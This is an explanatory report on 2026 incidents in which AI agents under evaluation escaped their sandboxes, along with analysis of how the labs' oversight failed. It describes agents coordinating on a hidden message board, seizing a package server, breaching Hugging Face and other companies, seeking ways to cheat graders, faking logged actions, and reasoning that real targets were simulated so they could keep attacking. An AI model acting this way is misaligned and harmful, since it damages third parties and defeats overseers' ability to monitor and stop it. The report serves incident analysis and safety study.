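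OpenAI switched off its product filters for capability evaluations. It had an automated system for monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but used it mainly on the coding agents its employees used. As a result, the agents being evaluated had the fewest safeguards and were among those whose reasoning OpenAI monitored least.

Each of these arrangements had a practical purpose. OpenAI has not said when it adopted them or whether anyone recorded them as exceptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the environment had loosened over time, which would count as drift, or had always been this loose.

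### From the first unplanned file to the restarted tests

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write their first unplanned file to the package server | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents there | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| About May 26 | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team | Unknown |
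| June 27 | An alert leads back to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff | The run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The server fails, and staff find an administrator-level compromise | Incident responders | Take the server offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Repairs are in place | OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | Resume the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
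| July 11–13 | Agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Cut off the intruders |
| July 19 | An alert flags odd activity around the server's accounts | Incident responders | Stop the tests |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials link the agents to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Contain the agents and, a day later, tell the public |

The trouble began with tasks the agents could not do. On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents, but failed and left a file on the server.

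Four days later, another agent could not open a protein database it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for the file. By May 13, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential already let them write to the server, so they did not have to exploit any software flaw.

By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the package server, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team, say whom the team told, or report any decision. Any action the team took did not close this route, since OpenAI lists another connection through the server to an outside site on June 4.

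In the Bloomberg article *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were using a software vulnerability to reach the internet. This goes slightly further than OpenAI's own account, because a team can see forbidden connections in a log without knowing how an agent made them.

The June 27 alert was about an agent scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests in which a model has to attack software through a specified weakness. They found that agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI has not published their reasons.

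The agents already had more control than the alert showed. The day before the alert, some had used a flaw in the server's software to gain administrator rights, and by June 29 they were running their own commands on the server. OpenAI says responders found the compromise on July 5, so the staff on call in June probably did not know about it.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. The next day responders found a user account, plug-ins and settings that nobody at OpenAI had authorized. They took the server offline, and a rebuilt one was running early on July 6. They also withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests that agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication.

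On July 6, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI does not say that anyone relied on these rejections as a test. They would have been a poor one because, by the arithmetic used for the shuttle flights, three failed attempts in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 percent.

The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server went online, an agent reached a public website. That afternoon, agents began leaving messages for one another again, using a different function of the same software.

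### The breach and how OpenAI learned of it

Between July 10 and July 13, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and combined them with weaknesses in the company's systems to widen their access. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, and an internal research model, which did most of the work. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

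Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and announced three days later that someone had broken in. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

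The discovery began when a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19 about unusual activity around the package server's accounts. Responders started stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had broken further into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

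On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognized two of them as ones it had already replaced after the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. OpenAI might have needed longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not detected the attack and published what it knew.

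### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days on site over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

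Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the main message board joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack lay outside their task. They joined mainly to help the group find a way to cheat.

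The investigators disagree with OpenAI's initial description of the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tests. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer for any ExploitGym task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

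The attack also ended partly by accident. Early on July 12, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an external process killed the runs, but they could not identify it. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ran from June 26 to July 13, and excluded the incidents during training in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and its own investigation and response. The three researchers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

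The investigators acknowledged other weaknesses in their work. They worried that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing. They also had so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the attacking agents' point of view.

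These limits matter less for the agents' conduct after the restart, because the investigators had plenty of direct evidence of it. But the investigators could add almost nothing about what staff knew and decided in May and June. The main source for that period is OpenAI, which published its report in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. A company in that position has reason to word its account carefully, which makes OpenAI's main admission, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", more believable.

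### What reporters added to OpenAI's account

Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and the real messages they had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues partly fill both gaps. They quote many messages, and they report that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that an agent would fail if it used another method. It is not public whether the agents also had a rule about staying out of other companies' systems.

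OpenAI's account of the May events may also be incomplete. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from May 13. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents, but nobody found evidence that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its technical report does describe an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but it doesn't describe the wider probing that Wiedermann-Moeller reported.

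The New York Times published the most serious allegation about OpenAI's leaders in late September, in an article that also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

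The Times saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, but the paper did not name the employees or publish the emails in full. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Employees told the paper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, were responsible for many daily security decisions. The article does not establish that either of them knew about the message board.

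The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report of a different warning that OpenAI's approach to training could lead to a hacking incident. Earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments. This would make the July breach less surprising, although the passage The Stack quotes does not identify who gave or received the warning.

In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether OpenAI had broken its own written safety policy, quoting AI safety experts who thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which the policy required the company to pause their development. That policy deals mainly with what a model can do. The decisions in May and June also raise the simpler question of whether runs should continue once staff know that agents have got around the network rules.

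### How far the decisions fit Vaughan's cycle

OpenAI's decision on June 27 fits Vaughan's five-step cycle better than its other decisions do. An alert was the signal, and on-call staff acknowledged it by tracing it to a particular evaluation. Their investigation served as the review, and they accepted the risk in the advice they gave. The run continued until the server failed a week later.

This was accepted deviance, because OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, and staff who knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network let them continue. The acceptance was much less formal than NASA's. NASA headquarters signed a waiver after several levels of review, while at OpenAI a few people on call seem to have made a judgment during one shift. No one has published the standard they applied.

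The record for late May covers only the first part of the cycle, in which agents broke the network rules and a team noticed. If the team reported this and someone decided to let the runs continue, it would be another case of accepted deviance, a month earlier than the other one. If the team told nobody who could act, communication failed and nobody with authority accepted the rule-breaking. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing what the team wrote and who read it.

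The first three steps were clear in July, when responders opened a formal security incident, found the flaw and reviewed the damage. They then repaired the flaw, as an organization should, instead of accepting it, but the repair was narrower than the problem. It dealt with the software that agents had exploited, not with why they had attacked the server. Similarly, NASA's engineers had kept adjusting the putty and the leak check around a joint whose design was unsound.

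According to OpenAI, the leaders who restarted the tests did not understand the agents' communication, so they may not have realized they were leaving anything open. If so, they made the decision with incomplete information and did not knowingly accept a departure.

The public record also contains no evidence of a baseline shift. To repeat the cycle Vaughan described, staff would have had to treat the quiet weeks after May as a reason not to worry in June, or the June decision as a precedent for July. They may have done so, but habits had little time to form. Less than seven weeks passed between the team's observation and the breach, whereas NASA tolerated eroded seals for more than four years.

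Staff might have grown used to models cheating even earlier. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem found in all leading models, and says it has patched most of the cases it has observed. People who see models cheat every week might easily treat a message board as one more case of cheating. That would resemble the normalization Vaughan described, but it remains a guess until someone publishes what the on-call staff were thinking.

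The exemption from filters depended on the sandbox isolating the agents. Staff knew by June 27 that it was not doing so, and OpenAI should then have reviewed the exemption. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. The tests resumed in July without the filters, and OpenAI reports no discussion of whether the exemption still made sense.

### Unknown flaws and a more capable model

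OpenAI's account emphasizes software flaws that nobody knew about. These explain how the agents got out in July, but not why the tests were still running after agents had exploited two other flaws in the same server, one by late May and one in June. After the second, it was reasonable to expect a third, and patching each flaw as it appeared could not protect OpenAI against the next one.

Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted by The Stack, argues that the agents never needed a live connection to the server. They could have asked a person or another system for packages and collected them from a read-only location. Tests that needed a new package would have had to wait, but the route would have been removed regardless of any flaws in the software. OpenAI came to a similar view after the breach and removed Artifactory from the environment.

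A jump in capability better explains the scale of the attack. *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources carried by Business Standard, reports that a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack. Staff who judged the risk of running a stronger model in an old sandbox by what earlier models had managed could have badly underestimated it.

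However, agents had already behaved in similar ways in May, when they built a message board, reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. Someone who knew about all three would have had less reason to be surprised by what happened in July, though the speed might still have been surprising.

On July 1, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that large models might try to take over a system "in an overzealous fashion" while attempting to help. He recommended running each agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system core, which makes escape harder. OpenAI did not require such machines for all workloads in this research environment until July 20, which suggests that some had been running without them. Stronger isolation would not have closed the route through the package server, however, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access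 to it.

### Training that rewarded cheating

Training explains the agents' behavior better than either the flaws or their capability. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed records of its training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the setup to copy the original and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no such option. It took control of the underlying system to change the time and was also rewarded.

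During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. Unauthorized communication did not increase much overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this happened because the models had been trained to cooperate through an official tool, where cooperation had been rewarded.

ExploitGym then gave such a model a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

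The faulty rewards were latent errors, which staff apparently discovered only afterwards. But they made the delay in dealing with the board more harmful, because the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet through the server. Switching to the rebuilt server erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. Within a day of the restart, agents had found another way to leave notes.

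When a company leaves a hole in its containment during training, it may also be teaching the next model to look for holes. If so, the risk would grow even during a month without incidents after the first warning. NASA and Pirbright did not face this problem. A damaged seal did not make the next seal more likely to fail, and a leaking drain did not make the virus better at escaping.

### What leaders were told

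OpenAI's statement about its leaders fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. One team saw the board in May, on-call staff recognized it in June, and the people in charge of incident response still did not understand it in July. The early incidents occurred during training, and the June alert occurred during an evaluation. OpenAI later said that such cases did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

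On-call staff had advice to give on June 27, written or at least spoken, and a week later responders were repairing the same server. Someone could have connected the two events by searching for recent alerts about the server. It is hard to tell from outside whether nobody searched or the record of the first alert was too thin to be useful.

If the Times report is accurate, executives had heard that monitoring during tests was too weak and had put the release schedule first. In that case, the details of the message board didn't reach leaders, but the general warning did, and production pressure outweighed it. This is closer to the popular account of Challenger, in which managers overrode people who warned them, than to Vaughan's. Both accounts can be true, since executives who decline to pay for better monitoring will afterwards hear less about what their agents are doing.

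Leaders may still not have heard everything. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of similar cases. By then it had emerged that agents had also spent about two months using a neglected German programming wiki. Reuters reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after other people had made them public. OpenAI may have been withholding these incidents or may not have found them.

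### OpenAI's estimate of what its newer monitoring would have caught

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation. The company says that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators did not check this estimate because OpenAI's remedies were outside their scope, and OpenAI has not published the test behind it.

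Such a monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and Wijk and colleagues saw little interest in hiding them. But a monitor is easier to build for an attack that is already known, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behavior. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms, which matters because staff who are paged every night by false alarms might miss the alert for a real attack.

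The estimate is also modest, since agents first reached an outside website more than three days before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers. A page "more than a day" ahead could have come at the start of that period or two days into it.

Some of the evidence a monitor reads may also be unreliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, agents had successfully faked actions, so the record showed one command while the agent ran another. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the two statements may refer to different logs, but they still need reconciling before anyone relies on the monitor to reconstruct what an agent did.

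On June 27, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff had an alert and let the agents continue. Paging staff earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default after a serious alert, may therefore matter more than the detector.

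## Outside test environments that were wrongly believed to be offline

In other cases that came to light that summer, AI models broke into real organizations from test environments that the laboratories believed were offline. OpenAI's staff had received an alert on June 27, but apparently nobody noticed these break-ins for about six months. Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, supplied all the environments. Leading AI laboratories hire it to measure, before release, how well their models can attack computer systems. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from its environments.

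### How a laboratory and an outside tester divide the work

Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside firms give a laboratory more varied tests than it could build alone and an independent assessment of its models. The tests in question were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. One scenario from the firm Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's database. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

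Irregular creates the fictional company and its simulated network. The laboratory provides the model and switches off the filters that block attacks in its public products. In its tests, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the isolation depended on Irregular's settings. Neither company has said who was responsible for checking that the simulation was actually offline.

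### What the four laboratories reported

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing past runs for such cases and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified three incidents by July 24. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, and the earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

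Four of the six runs hit the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

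The other three laboratories gave less detail:

| Laboratory | Model | When it happened | Reported harm | How the laboratory learned of it | When it became public (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | January 2026, and from April | Several organizations' systems entered, credentials taken, data copied and deleted | Its own review of past runs | July 30 and September 9 |
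| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | One website broken into | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | Not given | One outside service broken into | Not stated | August 5 or 6 |
| Google | Gemini | May | Three companies' systems entered | Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July | September 18 |

OpenAI (2026) reported that a fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website. The model broke into that site and operated it with credentials it had found. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the Irregular incidents, but OpenAI's statement uses that name only for separate tests in Britain. Irregular had identified no harm beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

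Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune after The Information, a technology news site, reported it. The News quotes Meta as saying that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter, among other things, how it authorizes weaker safeguards for tests. Authorizing weaker safeguards was Meta's decision, even if the open connection was Irregular's fault.

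Sabin (2026) writes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed its three incidents after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In one, Gemini guessed the password of a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other two, it used credentials that were already public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities.

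### How the models reacted to signs that a target was real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real. It continued because it assumed that a company with the target's name that was reachable from the exercise must be part of it. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized that the system it had entered was real.

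In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model, a research model, was the one that had stopped. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers reran the models from different points in the transcripts and altered the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

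Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that in July the company had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence, but a model may call its surroundings simulated because that would justify continuing.

According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping itself each time. But Gemini had already entered three companies' systems when it stopped. The network barrier had failed, and Google was treating the model's judgment as a substitute for it.

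Anthropic's later tests give reason to doubt that substitute. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true. They might therefore behave better on the real internet.

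### One assumption, from the agreement to the prompt

The belief that these tests were offline began with an agreement, or what each side took to be one. Anthropic calls the cause both a "misconfiguration", which would mean someone entered the wrong setting, and a "misunderstanding", in which case Irregular may have used the setting it intended. An unnamed source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which were typically internet-enabled. Irregular, however, told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini should not have been able to get online. Still, Irregular considers controlled internet access essential to some realistic tests, so an open connection may have looked less odd to its engineers than to Anthropic's. Writing down who would block the connection and who would confirm that it was blocked could have exposed the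 disagreement before the first run.

Once the machines were ready, anyone with access to them could have tried to load a public web page from inside the environment. This check takes seconds and would have revealed the mistake whichever company had made it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April, it had begun a large effort to harden its own systems, which included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. That work missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran.

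Anthropic then wrote the unchecked assumption into its prompts, telling Claude as a fact that it had no internet access but not which systems it was allowed to attack. The false statement gave Claude a reason to treat every real system as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase the limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the barrier fails.

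A better check of the fictional company's name would have prevented only some of the harm. Irregular had checked the name but missed a little-known website that shared it. The shared name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7, the OpenAI incident and at least one of Google's, but the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model required only an open internet connection.

Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards was unlikely to reveal the problem. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. They usually came after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of attacks that the model was supposed to make. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had at most about a 10 percent chance of including an incident (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Testing the connection directly would have been far more effective, because it was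 open whether or not a model used it. A live monitor would also have had time to act, since each of Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic's own review had a similar flaw. It used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the agent missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review, and they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in the missed runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious. This wider search was more reliable because it looked for traces of a connection and didn't rely on beliefs about which environments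 had one.

A monitor can also adopt the false assumption of the model it watches. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing in the environment was real. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and the filters Anthropic had switched off for the tests would have blocked all three.

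### Four laboratories and one tester

A laboratory that asked its rivals before July 2026 whether they had any trouble with Irregular's tests would have learned little from their clean records, because none of them had noticed the open connection either. Safety barriers that share a component can fail together, and here the barriers belonged to competing companies that shared a tester. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top laboratories trust to evaluate their most advanced systems. Each laboratory may have trusted it partly because the others did.

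Sharing a tester did help once someone had found the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI. If the laboratories had used four separate testing firms, each laboratory might have had to find the problem on its own.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent failures by models. This explains well how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there, or why Gemini stopped when Opus 4.7 carried on.

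### The British tests with internet access on

From July 25 to July 28, AISI, the UK government's testing institute, ran a cyber evaluation in which it deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters, known as cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed the internet to download tools, and the institute wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It turned off the filters to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

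The evaluation compared two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

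The agents worked in virtual machines that kept them apart from AISI's own systems, and none tried to break out. However, AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a machine on the morning of July 28, up to three days after the activity began. Staff began reviewing the agents' actions within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had taken hours to begin doing the same on July 19.

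OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made agents believe the task could not be solved within its limits. This may have led them to look elsewhere, though agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

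Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network restrictions and called the outcome "entirely unsurprising". AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The cyber tests were a standing exception. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It did not say when it made that judgment or whether anyone had set a date to review it.

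### Irregular's explanation and the outside reviews

Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, which it says it fixed before Anthropic's disclosure on July 30, and treats all the public disclosures as one underlying issue. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents, and only one of them involved a matching name. The incidents shared the open connection, and Irregular does not explain in its post how the connection came to be open or how long it stayed open.

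Irregular also argues that the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That may be true of the models' skill, but Anthropic is most worried about what Mythos 5 was willing to do. Irregular says it waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but its undated post seems to come from August, and Google confirmed its incidents only in September.

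The Record quotes Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, calling the post "full of excuses". The Record also suggests that Irregular may have contradicted itself by planning to expand manual review after calling it insufficient. This objection is weaker, because Irregular wrote that manual review was still necessary and planned to add other checks.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, the non-profit whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, for an independent review of all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers had received the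 same access to internal systems as employees. These are better terms than OpenAI gave its investigators, who had to ask the company for data.

As Anthropic describes it, the agreement does not cover Irregular's work for the other three laboratories. AISI also intends to use METR for its own review, so much of the field may come to depend on one reviewer. METR tests models itself and could have made similar mistakes, though METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

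### How far normalization explains these cases

Vaughan's cycle starts when someone acknowledges a signal of danger. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until July, and nobody has published evidence of an earlier warning. On that record, the Irregular cases began as a latent error. Such errors seem to be common. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found various other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

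It is harder to explain why the error lasted from at least January until July across four customers. Each laboratory seems to have trusted the tester's environment, much as laboratories that received Dugway's anthrax samples trusted the certificate. In Rasmussen's terms, skipping the check made sense for each company only if the other was doing it. Irregular's two- or three-day turnarounds probably left little time to question the arrangement, though Irregular does not blame its deadlines.

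This counts as drift if the companies used to test the connection before each evaluation and then stopped, but not if they never tested it. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, so it could settle the question for its own tests by publishing which checks it made that year.

If Sabin's source is right that the tests typically had internet access, Irregular's engineers may have known the connection was open and considered it normal. The case would then look more like the structural secrecy at Pirbright, since what the contractor knew would not have reached its customers.

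AISI's tests come closer to normalization, because people knew about the risk and had accepted it. Uneventful tests with earlier models may have made it easy not to revisit that decision. But AISI allowed internet access by default in these tests, so nobody had to excuse breaking a rule, and the default did not loosen over time. The models became more capable until the original reason for allowing it no longer held. AISI now intends to make staff justify internet access for each test.

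## Pauses, restarts and further incidents after the July breaches

After the July breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing, added safeguards and restarted. An OpenAI model got past its network limits again in September, and in October agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring. These incidents happened even though such a public failure in July should have interrupted any drift toward looser containment, because nobody could still point to a clean record.

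OpenAI had already stopped its cybersecurity tests for a few days in early July, while it rebuilt the package server. It also paused work on three other occasions:

| Pause (2026) | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Basis for restarting | What it restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | A long-running model worked around its sandbox | Employees' use of that model | New safeguards did better when OpenAI replayed old failures | Limited internal use |
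| July and August | The Hugging Face breach, then signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and for two weeks some training | New isolation and monitoring rules | Work that met the rules, one workload at a time |
| September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Agents tried to break out, and staff repaired what they found | Training and internal use |

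In its accounts of the first two pauses, OpenAI does not name anyone who ordered the stop or approved the restart. News reports attribute the September decisions only to the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who ended each pause were independent of those waiting for the model.

### The model OpenAI suspended before the breach

The first pause concerned a research model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using the model, it often kept looking for a way out after the sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models gave up.

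In one internal test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post results on a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the technique, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later built on it in its own entry.

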